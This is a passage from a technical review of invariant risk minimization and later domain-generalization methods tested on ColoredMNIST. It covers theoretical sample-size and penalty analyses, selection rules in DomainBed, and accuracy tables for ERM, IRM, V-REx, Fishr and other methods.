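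Zhou and colleagues present this result as conditional on an assumption. A well-known problem about finding hidden groups in random networks motivates the assumption, but they don't derive it from that problem. The difficulty lies in finding the predictive combination, and a learner with a single environment and no spurious feature would have the same trouble. The added spurious number is easy to detect, because its link to the label visibly changes between environments. ColoredMNIST doesn't meet the assumption, since an ordinary network learns to recognize handwritten digits quickly.

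The second result is about sample size. Here the stable features are Gaussian with the same distribution everywhere, the label is a linear function of them plus noise, and each spurious feature is the label times an environment-specific factor plus noise. Zhou and colleagues measure how much environments differ by γ. It is roughly the largest gap between environments in the average value of a spurious feature, among inputs with the same stable features. With d dimensions in total, of which k are stable, the critical number of examples per environment is

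n* ∝ k(d − k) / (number of environments × γ²)

Well below n*, every method has a large error on some problem of this kind. Well above it, some method has an error that keeps shrinking as the data grow, though that method may be slow. Halving γ quadruples the data needed, while doubling the number of environments only halves the amount needed from each. If the factors are identical in all environments, no amount of data is enough.

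The 1/γ² rule also requires the environments to vary in every spurious direction, so there must be at least d − k + 1 of them, the same number that Rosenfeld and colleagues found. Zhou and colleagues use 4 environments in their default simulations, which have 20 dimensions, 4 of them stable, so the condition would require 17. They note that recovery can still be possible with fewer environments if the spurious variation has a simpler structure. In the simulations, raising γ from 0.1 to 0.6 increased the share of stable features correctly identified from 20% to 100%, a larger gain than from using ten times as much data (70% to 100%). Exhaustive search needed up to 27 times fewer examples than the best fast method.

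ColoredMNIST has binary labels and nonlinear features, so the theorem doesn't apply to it directly. In the two-bit model, its γ would be 0.1: given a shape that suggests label 1, the average colour is 0.4 in one environment and 0.3 in the other. Zhou and colleagues ran their own ColoredMNIST experiments with γ defined as the difference between the training flip rates, which for the original dataset is also 0.1. They used 0, 0.4 and 0.8. If the rule carried over, the original would need 16 times as much data as their middle setting. Their main results, for γ = 0.4, are these accuracies on shifted test data:

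| Training images | Grey images | Colour suppressed by an added penalty | IRM | ERM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 82.0% | 74.5% | 72.0% | 69.0% |
| 2,000 | 93.0% | 91.5% | 91.0% | 90.0% |

These numbers cannot come from the original recipe. With 25% label noise, a model given only grey images cannot exceed 75% accuracy except by luck, and here it reaches 93%. Zhou and colleagues don't report a noise rate. Either at most about 7% of the labels were noisy, or they scored the models against the labels from before flipping. The simplest explanation is that there was no label noise, in which case the dataset contains no concept shift. ERM's 90% would fit this explanation, since ERM also did well on the noise-free version discussed earlier once it had enough data.

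The comparison across values of γ also does not isolate the effect of more informative environments, which Zhou and colleagues credit for IRM's improvement. With 2,000 images, raising γ from 0 to 0.8 increased IRM's accuracy on the worst group of images from 61% to 84%, but it also increased the accuracy of ERM, which ignores environments, from 54% to 76%. If there were two training environments, as in the original, flip rates that differ by 0.8 must average between 0.4 and 0.6, so colour is nearly useless on the pooled data and there is little spurious correlation left for IRM to remove. IRM also beat ERM by 7 points at γ = 0, where the flip rates are equal and comparing environments gives no information about colour.

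The same applies to their tests on photographs. For CelebA (hair colour in portraits, with gender as the spurious feature) and Waterbirds, they created the "high diversity" setting by reducing the shared spurious bias from 0.9 to 0. ERM's worst-group accuracy rose from 76% to 89% on CelebA and from 68% to 84% on Waterbirds, and IRM ended only 1 and 2 points higher than ERM. These experiments show that models do better when the shortcut is weaker, which is not what the theorem claims.

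### Removing a shortcut or only shrinking it

The remaining theory concerns what a penalty does as its weight increases. Wang and colleagues predict this by expanding each objective around zero reliance on the shortcut and keeping the first few terms. They use this approximation because if a method works, the model's reliance on the shortcut ends up small, and the lowest powers of a small quantity dominate.

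Their basic model has one feature X and two weights in sequence, like a minimal neural network. The prediction is w·θ·X, so the reliance on the feature is w·θ. Let a be the strength of the feature's link to the label, q its mean square, μ the weight decay (a standard small penalty on the weights themselves), and s how much the feature varies between environments. A penalty can contribute a term in w², with weight λ₂, or one in (w·θ)², with weight λ₄. At the end of training,

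reliance = max(0, a − √(μ(μ + λ₂s))) / (q + λ₄s)

With a = 0.6, q = 1, s = 1, μ = 0.2 and no penalty, the reliance is 0.4. The w² term cuts it to 0.11 at λ₂ = 1 and to exactly zero for λ₂ ≥ 1.6. The (w·θ)² term cuts it to 0.2 at λ₄ = 1 and 0.04 at λ₄ = 10, but never to zero. A perfectly stable feature has s = 0, so neither term affects it.

Whether an objective removes a shortcut therefore depends on whether its expansion starts with second or fourth powers of the weights. Penalizing differences in the average of w·X gives a term in w². IRMv1 squares a derivative that is already proportional to w·θ, so it starts at the fourth power. Its next term is negative, which can make reliance go back up as the penalty grows. The predictions for thirteen established methods are:

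| Predicted effect on a shortcut | Methods, with what each one compares or changes |
|---|---|
| Removes it at a finite penalty weight | MMD-mean (average features), CORAL-full (averages and covariances), Gaussian MMD (whole feature distributions), IGA (gradients of the risks) |
| Shrinks it but leaves some | CORAL-cov (covariances only), Fishr (how gradients vary among examples), V-REx (the risks themselves), IRMv1 (with possible reversals and sharp drops) |
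| Reduces it, then levels off | GroupDRO (weights the worst environments more) |
| Becomes unstable | DANN (hides the environment from a second classifier), Fish/MLDG (rewards gradients that point the same way) |
| No systematic effect | ERM, Mixup (trains on averages of pairs of examples) |

The leading coefficient of the expansion is the average squared correlation between feature and label, which is large for stable features too. In ColoredMNIST it would be 0.25 for shape and 0.5 for colour. IRMv1 therefore penalizes both features when the model's reliance on them is near zero, and only the higher-order terms distinguish them. This helps explain why IRMv1 is awkward to tune.

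In simulations with the two-weight model, the measured thresholds closely matched the predicted ones, although 24 of the 52 settings had too few usable points to estimate a threshold. In finite samples, the average of a stable feature also differs slightly between environments by chance, and a strong matching penalty shrinks that difference by making the model rely less on the feature. This began at lower penalty weights with 256 examples per environment than with 8,192.

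Wang and colleagues then tested all thirteen methods on MNIST. The task and label noise are the same as in ColoredMNIST, but the images are grey and the shortcut is a bright patch in the upper left corner. The patch predicts the noisy label correctly on 83% to 87% of images in the four training environments, and on 15% in the test environments. As in ColoredMNIST, the shortcut is more accurate than the digit in training, and P(Y|X) changes across environments.

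They divided the digits among environments in two ways. In one, every environment contains the same digit images with the same flipped labels, and only the patches differ. In the other, the environments contain different images, matched for digit and number of flips, and each has a quarter as many images. The table gives results at selected penalty weights. Patch response is how much the patch changes the model's output, relative to ERM. AUC is the probability that a model scores a random image with one label above a random image with the other, so 0.5 is chance. A perfect digit classifier would have a test AUC of 0.75 because of the label noise.

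| Digits in the environments | Method | Patch response | AUC for the true digit class | Test AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same | ERM | 1 | 0.977 | 0.215 |
| Same | MMD-mean | 0.010 | 0.981 | 0.734 |
| Same | CORAL-full | 0.010 | 0.980 | 0.731 |
| Same | V-REx | 0.006 | 0.974 | 0.735 |
| Same | Fishr | 0.008 | 0.978 | 0.735 |
| Different | ERM | 1 | 0.977 | 0.217 |
| Different | V-REx | 0.088 | 0.961 | 0.545 |
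| Different | Fishr, lower weight | 0.150 | 0.967 | 0.552 |
| Different | Fishr, higher weight | 0.013 | 0.914 | 0.543 |

When the digits were the same, four methods came close to the 0.75 limit. Two are from the group that should remove a shortcut and two from the group that should only shrink it, so the distinction made little practical difference here. IRMv1 and IGA damaged the digit feature at lower penalty weights, and CORAL-cov kept much of its patch response over most of its range.

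When the digits differed between environments, no method did nearly as well. V-REx reduced its response to the patch by 91% and could still recognize digits, but its test AUC was only 0.545. Its response to the digit had also shrunk, so the small remaining patch response was enough to change the ranking. MMD-mean and CORAL-full varied so much between runs that some runs no longer recognized digits. This setting is the more realistic of the two because real environments contain different examples, but it also has less data per environment, and the experiment can't separate the effect of different digits from the effect of less data. The experiment also doesn't show that someone could have found the good penalty weights in the first setting without the test data. Those weights ranged from 30,000 for V-REx to 30 million for Fishr.

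The ranking of methods would probably change on ColoredMNIST. The patch appears on about 43% of images in one training environment and 57% in another, so mean matching can detect the difference. In ColoredMNIST, half the images are red in both environments, so the w² term that lets MMD-mean remove the patch is zero for colour, apart from sampling error. IGA would keep its second-order term, which depends on the change in colour's correlation with the label.

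## The original experiment and its repetitions

The theory describes ideal learners, or the limits of real ones, so experiments are needed to show what ordinary networks do with ColoredMNIST's two training environments. Arjovsky and colleagues ran the first one in 2019.

### The 2019 results

Arjovsky and colleagues trained small fully connected networks with ERM and with IRM, ten times each. For reference, they also trained ERM on grey images, so that it could not use colour. The table gives the mean accuracy and standard deviation over the ten runs, in percent. The last two columns give the accuracy that a perfect colour rule (for ERM) or a perfect shape rule (for the others) would achieve.

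| Model | Training | Test | Ideal rule, training | Ideal rule, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4 ± 0.2 | 17.1 ± 0.6 | 85 | 10 |
| IRM | 70.8 ± 0.9 | 66.9 ± 2.5 | 75 | 75 |
| ERM on grey images | 73.5 ± 0.2 | 73.0 ± 0.4 | 75 | 75 |

IRM's accuracy was 17 points lower than ERM's in training but 50 points higher in the test. Its test accuracy was within about 6 points of that of the networks trained without colour.

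None of the measured values equals the ideal one. The recipe suggests some reasons, but these are inferences, not something the experiment tested.

ERM's training accuracy of 87.4% is higher than any rule could score on fresh images from the pooled training environments, so the networks had probably memorized some of their training images, including noisy labels. This may also explain why they scored 17% in the test rather than 10%. When colour gives the wrong label for a training image, shape gives the right one three quarters of the time, as with a green 7 labelled 1. A network that has memorized many such images may also give label 1 to similar green 7s in the test, where that label is right 96% of the time. Following shape on only 11% of the test images where shape and colour disagree would raise the score from 10% to 17%.

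For IRM, the drop of 4 points from training to test suggests that the networks still used colour a little. A model that follows colour on a random 5% of images and shape on the rest would show about that drop if its shape predictions were right about 70% of the time. With 25% label noise, a model with that accuracy puts the digit in the correct half nine times out of ten, compared with 96% of the time for the grey networks, which scored 73%. By this rough estimate, IRM lost about 5 points to poor digit recognition and 3 to its remaining use of colour.

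Arjovsky and colleagues also checked for invariance directly. Each network outputs one number per image, so they plotted how often images with a given output had label 1, with a separate curve for each environment. The curves coincide for an invariant predictor. IRM's curves were closer together than ERM's but separated at extreme outputs. They suggest that this is because few images produce such outputs, which makes small differences between environments hard to estimate and therefore hard to remove.

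The result is repeatable with the same code and settings. In *Fishr*, Ramé, Dancette and Cord (2022) repeated the experiment ten times and measured accuracies of 86.4% in training and 14.0% in the test for ERM, and 71.0% and 65.6% for IRM. On grey test digits, accuracy was 71.0% for ERM and 66.1% for IRM. If the same networks were used for the grey digits, then ERM's networks had learned the shapes quite well but their predictions followed colour instead whenever it was present.

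### Settings chosen with the test data

According to Kamath and colleagues, Arjovsky and colleagues picked ERM's settings arbitrarily in the 2019 comparison but tuned IRM's. For IRM, they trained networks with many random settings and kept the one whose lowest accuracy across the three environments, including the test environment, was highest. On that criterion the colour rule scores 10% and the shape rule 75%, so this way of choosing settings alone favoured networks that ignored colour.

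The hyperparameter search varied the size and timing of IRM's penalty weight, the hidden layer size (64 to 511 units), the learning rate (about 0.0003 to 0.003), and the ordinary penalty on large weights (over a thousandfold range).

Kamath and colleagues trained ERM and IRMv1 100 times each, with fresh random settings from the same ranges and a new split of the data each time. They used squared loss so that they could compare the results with the two-bit model, and they reported the whole spread of test losses instead of only the best. They also marked the network with the lowest training objective, which a user without test data might have chosen. For IRMv1, they computed that objective with λ fixed at one million.

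On the original task, IRMv1's test losses were much lower than ERM's across the range of settings, though not quite as low as the ideal shape predictor's. But the IRMv1 network with the best value of the training objective did notably worse on the test than a predictor that always outputs 0.

Memorizing may again be the reason. A network that outputs the exact label for every training image has zero training risk. Its IRMv1 penalty is also zero, because the derivative is the average of (f − Y)·f, and f − Y is zero on every image. The network that memorized the most can therefore have the lowest objective, even if it relies on colour for every image it has not seen.

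They repeated the experiment on the task where they had proved that IRMv1 should do worse than ERM, with 10% label noise and training flip rates of 0.2 and 0.25. The two methods had about the same test loss. For each method, the network with the best training objective did about as well as always outputting 0. So IRMv1 lost its advantage, as they predicted, but it did not do worse than ERM.

Kamath and colleagues suspected that ordinary networks entangle shape and colour too much for the theory to apply cleanly. They built a network with separate branches for the grey image and the colour, which made the failure more visible. It was clearest when they also swapped the roles, making colour the stable feature and the digit the unreliable one. It was generally harder to see with logistic loss.

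### Three rules for choosing a model

DomainBed, the test suite that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built, applies one selection procedure to every method. For each method and test environment, they trained networks with 20 random settings, holding back a fifth of each environment's images for selection. They repeated the whole study three times with new random choices. For ColoredMNIST they used a small convolutional network, a type better suited to images than the original fully connected one. They compared three rules for picking the final model:

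- Training-environment validation picks the network with the highest accuracy on the held-back images from the training environments. It assumes that the test data resemble the training data.
- Leave-one-out validation trains each setting with one training environment missing and measures accuracy on the missing one. After each training environment has had its turn, the setting with the best average wins, and a final network trains on all of them. This assumes that the training and test environments are random draws from one population of environments.
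- Test-environment validation, which they call an oracle, picks the network with the highest accuracy on held-back images from the test environment. They do not consider it a valid way to benchmark a method. To limit the advantage, they allowed one look at the test data per setting and trained every network for the same number of steps.

The table shows accuracy in percent, both when the test environment has the reversed colours and averaged over DomainBed's three choices of test environment.

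| Selection rule | ERM, reversed colours | IRM, reversed colours | ERM, average | IRM, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training-environment validation | 10.0 | 10.1 | 52.0 | 51.8 |
| Leave-one-out validation | 10.0 | 10.0 | 34.2 | 36.3 |
| Test-environment validation | 30.0 | 65.2 | 58.5 | 70.2 |

IRM's scores of 10.1% and 65.2% come from the same searches, each of which produced 20 networks. They differ because the two selection rules chose different networks. At least some of the IRM networks had learned to classify mostly by shape, but training-environment validation did not select them.

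The validation images have colour flip rates of 0.1 and 0.2, so the colour rule is right on 85% of them and the shape rule on 75%. A perfect shape network would therefore score 10 points lower than one that uses only colour, and selecting models by validation accuracy would favour the colour network. More validation images would only make this wrong choice more certain. Under this selection method, all nine methods in the first version of DomainBed scored between 10.0% and 10.5% on the reversed colours.

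Leave-one-out validation has the same weakness when the held-out environment and the remaining one have flip rates of 0.1 and 0.2. The colour rule works in both, with an average accuracy of 85%. IRM is at a further disadvantage because it trains on only one environment during selection and so cannot compare environments.

When the reversed environment is one of the two used for training, leave-one-out validation fails in a different way. A network that learns the colours in either training environment is wrong on most images in the other. Average validation accuracy is then 15% or lower, while a network that has learned nothing scores 50%. The rule may therefore select settings under which networks barely learn. That would explain why ERM scored only about 46% on these two easier splits and IRM about 49%, although both scored 72% to 73% under training-environment validation.

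Access to the test environment helped some methods more than others. ERM's best networks reached 30.0% accuracy on the reversed colours, still worse than guessing. MMD, which matches feature distributions across environments, reached 50.2%, about what a network would score by giving every image the same label. None of the others exceeded 41%. When Ramé and colleagues later ran a larger set of methods on DomainBed with test-environment validation, IRM again averaged about 10 points more than ERM, 67.7% compared with 57.8%.

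Model selection data can be useful even when they differ from the test data. In *Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift*, Galstyan, Khachatrian and colleagues (2020) trained their own method on handwritten 5s, 6s and 9s, with two colours for each digit. The model they selected for its accuracy on images in the training colours scored 34% on images where the digits had exchanged colours, while the model they selected for its accuracy on images in entirely new colours scored 96% on the same test.

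### Which environments the method compares

Galstyan and colleagues also ran the original IRM code on two-label versions of their dataset, and divided the training data into environments in two ways. The first used four environments, each with a single fixed colour per label. The second used two environments, with each label's two colours in the ratio 60:40 in one and 40:60 in the other. IRM did no better than ERM in either case, while the baseline on grey images worked perfectly. Replacing the network with a convolutional one didn't help.

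They had expected IRM to be applicable, at least in theory, but its own criterion gives it no reason to reject colour in these data. Each colour in the training set belongs to only one label, so it implies that label with certainty in every training environment, whatever the proportions. The two environments differ in how often each label has each colour, P(C|Y), but the probability of each label given the colour, P(Y|C), is the same in both. The close-up photographs of cows and camels had the same property. Colour is unreliable only in the test data, so comparing the training environments cannot reveal the problem. The result shows how much IRM depends on the right kind of variation between environments, but it is not evidence that IRM fails when that variation is present.

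Adding other environments can make the problem easier. In *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations*, Salaudeen and Koyejo (2022) added a fourth environment to ColoredMNIST. They tried two versions of it, one with a flip rate of 0.3, where colour still usually matched the label, and one with a flip rate of 0.8, where it usually didn't, much as in the original test. The table gives accuracy in percent on the environment with flip rate 0.9, after test-environment validation. GroupDRO is the worst-case training method described earlier.

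| Flip rates in training | Accuracy of the colour rule on the pooled training data | ERM | IRM | GroupDRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 and 0.2 | 85 | 26.5 | 51.0 | 26.0 |
| 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 | 80 | 16.3 | 43.8 | 36.4 |
| 0.1, 0.2 and 0.8 | 63 | 52.6 | 51.7 | 71.4 |

When training included a flip rate of 0.8, GroupDRO nearly solved the task without any penalty for invariance. This is possible because the averaging argument behind the 75% ceiling also applies to flip rates of 0.2 and 0.8, so minimizing the highest training risk leads the model to rely on shape.

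Shape was also the better rule for ERM, since it is right on 75% of the pooled data and the colour rule on only 63%. ERM's score of 52.6% suggests that its networks still relied heavily on colour, which is easier to learn. GroupDRO also fell short in the row with flip rate 0.3. The best predictor for that environment follows shape, so GroupDRO should in theory score 75% on the reversed colours, but it scored 36.4%.

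IRM's accuracy stayed near chance in all three rows. It scored 51.0% on the original environments, well below the 65.2% that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz measured, perhaps because Salaudeen and Koyejo kept the existing methods at their default settings. With the extra flip rate of 0.3, IRM also scored 49% to 54% when any of the other three environments was the test environment, while ERM scored 73% to 75%.

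### Average and worst scores

Salaudeen and Koyejo object to averaging over test environments because a good average can hide a complete failure. When they selected models using the training environments, ERM scored 71.8%, 72.8% and 10.0% on the three test environments, averaging 51.5%. Two later methods in the same comparison had almost identical averages, 55.6% and 55.9%, but their lowest scores were 10.2% and 53.0%. The first improved mainly on an environment where ERM already did well, while the second scored between 53% and 60% in every environment.

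The lowest score separates these two cases and fits the goal of minimizing the worst-case risk, but it should be compared with the score of a predictor that gives every image the same label. Because the labels are balanced, that predictor scores 50% in each environment, so its lowest score is 40 points above ERM's even though it has learned nothing. A lowest score of 53% therefore shows that a model avoided relying on colour, but not that it learned to recognize the digits, for which the score has to approach 75%.

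### When the penalty starts

IRM's result also depends on the network's weights when the penalty takes effect. Arjovsky and colleagues point out that even for linear predictors under squared loss, the solutions that incur no penalty form several separate pieces, one of which contains the predictor that always outputs 0. Gradient descent can reach different pieces depending on where it starts.

In the two-bit model, suppose λ is so large that the penalty dominates. A predictor that starts close to zero moves to zero and stays there. A predictor that starts from the ERM solution, 0.29·X₁ + 0.60·X₂, gradually loses weight on colour, gains weight on shape, and ends at 0.5·X₁. Training with a strong penalty therefore reaches the shape predictor only if ordinary training has already moved the model away from zero.

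In the IRM code, the penalty weight is low for the first 190 steps and then jumps to a large value. Ramé and colleagues kept this schedule when they tested a different penalty, and they describe the early phase as a period in which the network learns predictive features with ERM. When the weight jumped, training accuracy fell abruptly and test accuracy rose.

Starting the penalty too late can also make it ineffective. If ordinary training continues until the network has memorized its training images, both the risk and the penalty are near zero, and increasing λ has little effect. Arjovsky and colleagues kept training short, which probably limited memorization, but they used test accuracy to choose when to increase λ, along with the other settings. Kamath and colleagues also varied the timing together with all the other settings in their 100 runs, so neither experiment isolates the effect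 of timing.

### Finding the rule and choosing it

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (Lopez-Paz was also an author of the IRM paper) argue that a method is incomplete without a rule for choosing its settings. Choosing them is also a learning problem, and it needs assumptions about how the test data relate to the training data. They allow that an incomplete method can be a useful stepping-stone in research. For such a method, they recommend openly using the test environment to choose the settings, limiting access to it, and not comparing the result with baselines that had no such access.

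The best defence of the 2019 experiment separates two questions: whether training with the IRM penalty can produce a network that follows shape, and whether a user could pick out that network without seeing the reversed colours. The evidence favours IRM on the first question. With equal access to the test data, IRM reached 65% in DomainBed and ERM reached 30%. Kamath and colleagues found a clear advantage over ERM across 100 random settings, so the advantage does not depend on picking one lucky network. Tuning on the test set accounts for only part of the gap in the 2019 table.

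Selecting a network using only the two training environments has not yielded one that follows shape under any rule tried so far. This holds for selection by validation accuracy, leave-one-out accuracy and the training objective.

A user could do better without having the reversed colours. An ideal shape network beats an ideal colour network in validation whenever colour is wrong on more than 25% of the validation images, so one labeled environment with a flip rate of 0.3 would be enough to choose correctly between those two. But a user who had a labeled environment in which colour was often wrong could also train on it, and training on one with a flip rate of 0.8 let GroupDRO reach 71% without IRM.

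## Later methods tested on ColoredMNIST

Colour predicts the label better than shape on the pooled training data, so a method needs information beyond pooled accuracy to favour shape. IRM uses the difference between the two training environments. Later methods compare the environments in other ways or use other information, such as a network that can recolour digits or a diagram of what may change. They also use different rules to choose the final model, and the rule alone can change the score on the reversed colours by 40 points. Scores from different papers are therefore comparable only when both the rule and the dataset match.

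### Comparing risks or gradients

The early alternatives to IRM use the same information. Krueger, Caballero and colleagues (2020), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, proposed V-REx, which penalizes differences in risk:

minimize over f the sum of Rᵉ(f) over the training environments + β × (the variance of those risks)

A model that relies on colour has a lower risk in the environment where colour is more reliable, while a model that uses only shape has the same risk in both environments and so incurs no penalty.

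In the two-bit model, the training risks of a predictor a·X₁ + b·X₂ differ by 0.2·b·(1 − a/2). The difference is zero for any a when b = 0. (It is also zero when a = 2, but then the risk is at least 1.5.) A large V-REx penalty weight β therefore drives b, the weight on colour, to 0, and minimising the risk then gives a = 0.5. Training with IRMv1 can get stuck near a = 0, but with V-REx, moving from there to a = 0.5 lowers the risk and adds no penalty. The same calculation with 10% label noise also gives the shape predictor, in a setting where Kamath and colleagues showed that IRMv1 can fail.

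Krueger and colleagues also proposed MM-REx, a version of worst-case training that allows negative weights on the training environments, so it can extrapolate beyond mixtures of them. In the two-bit model, the risk in the test environment equals eight times the risk in the first training environment minus seven times the risk in the second, because 8 × 0.2 − 7 × 0.1 = 0.9. Weights of 4 and −3 give a flip rate of 0.5, which is already enough to make the shape predictor the best choice.

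Equal risks are the wrong goal when the label is noisier in some environments than in others. In the earlier example with the graph X₁ → Y → X₂, predicting Y from the stable feature X₁ gives a mean squared error of 10 in one environment and 20 in the other. Copying the spurious feature X₂ gives an error of 1 in both, so V-REx with a large enough β would use only X₂. Krueger and colleagues found that V-REx did poorly on simulated data of this kind and that IRM did well.

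Fishr, which Ramé and colleagues proposed in 2022, computes the gradient of the loss on each training image with respect to the network's weights. It then penalizes differences between environments in the variance of these gradients across images. Like V-REx, part of this penalty discourages differences in risk between environments, because the gradient for the final bias term is the prediction minus the label, and the mean square of that gradient is the model's mean squared error. On ColoredMNIST, the squared difference between the two training risks was 0.01 for ERM and about 0.000004 for Fishr.

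The table adds V-REx and Fishr to the ERM and IRM results from a repetition of the 2019 experiment, with only the penalty changed. Accuracies are in percent.

| Method | Training | Reversed colours | Grey test digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 86.4 | 14.0 | 71.0 |
| IRM | 71.0 | 65.6 | 66.1 |
| V-REx | 71.7 | 67.2 | 68.6 |
| Fishr on all weights | 69.6 | 71.2 | 70.2 |
| Fishr on the feature layers only | 65.6 | 73.8 | 70.0 |

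The last row has the highest test score but not the most invariant predictor. A network that ignores colour should be about equally accurate in all three columns. The network in the last row was 8 points more accurate when the colours were reversed, so the penalty had apparently overcorrected. We would expect this gap if the network went against the colour on about 11% of images and followed shape on the rest. Fishr on all weights came closer to ignoring colour, with accuracies between 69.6% and 71.2%.

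All these scores depend on settings that Arjovsky and colleagues chose using the test data. Krueger and colleagues measured 68.7% for V-REx in the same way, and they printed such scores struck through for that reason. When they selected models on the training environments in DomainBed, V-REx averaged 52.1% over the three test environments and ERM averaged 52.0%.

V-REx had a clearer advantage over IRM when the training environments also contained different kinds of images. Krueger and colleagues made three variants of ColoredMNIST in which the environments differ in their mix of classes, digits or shades of colour, respectively. They tried 340 random settings at each level of difference. When the environments differed strongly, IRM never scored above 50% on the test, while V-REx did so with only 4.4%, 23.7% and 2.0% of the settings in the three variants. One likely reason for the advantage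 is that IRM's constraint compares environments only at feature values they share, whereas V-REx compares their risks, which is always possible.

More recent work tries to learn from the data which invariance to enforce. The method in *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026) first infers a causal graph and then applies the matching constraint. With 5,000 images per training environment, it inferred that the label causes the colour in 92% of runs and scored 45.2% on the reversed colours. ERM scored 27.2%, and IRM scored lower. The paper attributes IRM's result to enforcing the wrong invariance for this graph. But as long as the labels are balanced in every environment, shape satisfies IRM's condition whether the digit causes the label or the label causes the digit, so a training problem is a likelier explanation. The best score, 45.2%, is also below the 50% that a model would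 get by giving every image the same label.

### Recolouring the digits

Robey and colleagues use a generative model to train a classifier to ignore colour. They first train an image-translation network on the training images. It separates each image into its underlying content and a code for the environment, and it can redraw the same content with a new code. On ColoredMNIST, it can turn a red 5 into a green 5. They then train the classifier under the constraint that its outputs for an image and its redrawn copy differ by at most a small margin. They enforce this constraint with a penalty whose weight rises as long as the difference exceeds the margin.

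"Model-Based Domain Generalization" tests the method of the same name on DomainBed's version of ColoredMNIST with leave-one-out validation. The table gives accuracy in percent for each choice of test environment and includes three simpler variants of the method.

| Method | Test at p = 0.1 | Test at p = 0.2 | Test at p = 0.9 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 50.0 | 50.1 | 10.0 | 36.7 |
| IRM | 46.7 | 51.2 | 23.1 | 40.3 |
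| ERM with redrawn images added | 72.0 | 50.7 | 22.5 | 48.3 |
| Constraint as a penalty of fixed weight | 73.3 | 73.7 | 27.2 | 58.1 |
| Full method with redrawn images added | 72.7 | 71.4 | 33.2 | 59.0 |
| Full method | 73.7 | 68.4 | 63.5 | 68.5 |

IRM's 23.1% accuracy has a standard error of 10.7 points. If there were three repetitions, as is usual in DomainBed, these figures are consistent with two runs at about 10% and one at about 49%, so probably none of the trained models learned to classify by shape.

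The theory behind the method does not apply to ColoredMNIST. Robey and colleagues assume that redrawing an image leaves its label probabilities unchanged, so a classifier loses nothing by treating the two versions alike. They acknowledge that this dataset violates the assumption, since a red 7 and a green 7 have different label probabilities. The constraint still works because it prevents the classifier from using colour, whether or not colour is informative. In the two-bit model, it forces b to be 0, and the best remaining predictor is the shape predictor, which is unaffected when the colours reverse.

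The translation network probably learned to change colour because its design separates colour from content, and colour can change across a whole image while the strokes stay in place. It is unlikely to have learned this by comparing the environments, since half the images are red in both, and turning one environment into the other would only require shape and colour to agree on 70% of images instead of 65%. The method therefore assumes that whatever such a network varies is irrelevant to the label. This is a good assumption for handwritten digits, but it would be a bad one for judging whether fruit is ripe, because colour is evidence of ripeness.

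In principle, adding redrawn images to ordinary training should have been enough to stop classifiers relying on colour. If the network picked red or green at random for each copy, colour would match the label on 85% of the originals and 50% of the copies, or 67.5% overall, below the 75% for shape. The measured 22.5% suggests that the classifiers still relied on colour because it is easier to learn, or that the copies did not change colour often enough.

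Model selection may explain why the fixed penalty did so much worse than the full method on the reversed colours. The penalty's weight was chosen from between 0.5 and 10. Leave-one-out validation on flip rates of 0.1 and 0.2 gives higher scores to networks that use colour, so it would tend to select a weak penalty. The full method adjusts the weight during training, which leaves fewer colour-based networks to select. Robey and colleagues observed that the weight fell to zero in the two easier cases and rose when the test environment had reversed colours. This is consistent with the flip rates, because colour is almost useless on the pooled training data in the easier cases, so the classifier gains little by violating the constraint.

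The 32-point lead over ERM in the average is also partly due to the selection rule. In the two easier cases, ERM scores 72% to 73% with training-environment validation, but only 50% with the rule used here. Those two cases account for 44% of the lead. The improvement from 10.0% to 63.5% on the reversed colours is better evidence than the average lead that the method removes the shortcut.

### Balancing colours within one environment

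Li and Xie (2025), in *Feature Matching Intervention*, assume that ordinary training (ERM) will learn the spurious feature, and they use the resulting network to find that feature without comparing environments. They train a first network with ERM, group the training images by the label it predicts, and draw a subsample from each group with equal numbers of each true label. They then train a second network on these subsamples.

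In the pooled data, 85% of the red images have label 1. If the first network predicts 1 for red and 0 for green, balancing the labels within each colour keeps the 15% of images that the network misclassifies and an equal number of the others, 30% of the data in all. A red image in this subsample is equally likely to have either label, so colour alone does not predict the label. Shape still predicts it 75% of the time, because shape and colour are independent given the label. The subsample looks like data from an environment with a flip rate of 0.5, where the digits are coloured at random.

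The table gives accuracy on the reversed colours, in percent, for the three selection rules in DomainBed. Li and Xie ran each method ten times with its default settings.

| Selection rule | ERM | IRM | V-REx | Feature Matching Intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training-environment validation | 10.3 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 28.0 |
| Leave-one-out validation | 10.0 | 10.0 | 9.9 | 57.9 |
| Test-environment validation | 24.1 | 49.8 | 24.9 | 60.9 |

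The method also works with a single training environment, where IRM reduces to ERM. When trained only on data with a flip rate of 0.1 and validated on the test environment, it scored 71.1% on the reversed colours, compared with 12.1% for ERM. With validation on the training environment, it scored 30.7%.

The method's failures follow from its assumption. When the test environment has a flip rate of 0.1, the pooled training data have a flip rate of 0.55, so the first network should learn shape. Balancing its predictions makes shape useless to the second network, which is left with a weak tendency for colour to disagree with the label. A network that learned to predict the opposite of the label suggested by colour would be right on 10% of the test images. The measured accuracy was 22% to 27%, depending on the selection rule. When the test rate is 0.2, the training rates average 0.5 and neither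 feature is useful after balancing, so the second network should score 50%. It scored between 47.5% and 51.3%. Li and Xie suggest that more training steps would solve the problem, because subsampling discards data. But if the first network has learned shape, longer training on the balanced sample would not make shape useful again.

They recommend first checking the assumption by testing whether the first network's predictions have the same relation to the label in another environment. Their demonstration used 200 labeled images with the reversed colours. Someone with such images could also use them to choose a model.

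Their proof of the method does not cover ColoredMNIST. It relies on a lemma that no classifier can have an error below the label noise in any environment. The noise is 25%, but the colour rule has an error of only 10% in the second training environment. The calculation above explains why balancing still works here, as long as the first network learns colour.

### Supplying a causal diagram

*Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* (Jalaldoust, Bellot and Bareinboim, 2025) lets a user who knows what may change between environments encode that knowledge in a selection diagram, a causal graph with extra nodes that point to the variables whose mechanisms may differ. For ColoredMNIST, the diagram marks only the colour, so the method assumes that everything else about how the images and labels arise is the same in the unseen environment as in training.

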